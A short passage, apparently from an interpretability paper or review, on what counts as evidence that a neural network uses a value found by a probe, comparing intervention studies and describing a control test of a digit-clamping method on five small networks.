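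The strongest evidence that a network uses the number a probe finds comes from an intervention that produces a specific answer predicted in advance, with controls for copies and for random changes. By this standard, Satariyan and colleagues, who predicted an exact digit, have better evidence than Zhu and colleagues, who predicted only that the answer would rise.

A failed intervention also needs a control. Merin tested a clamp that avoids copied digits on five small networks known to use an unwritten value. It detected the value in only three, and in none after Merin weakened the signal used to find the value's directions. When the clamp kept at least 55% of the value's directions, it detected the value in all five.
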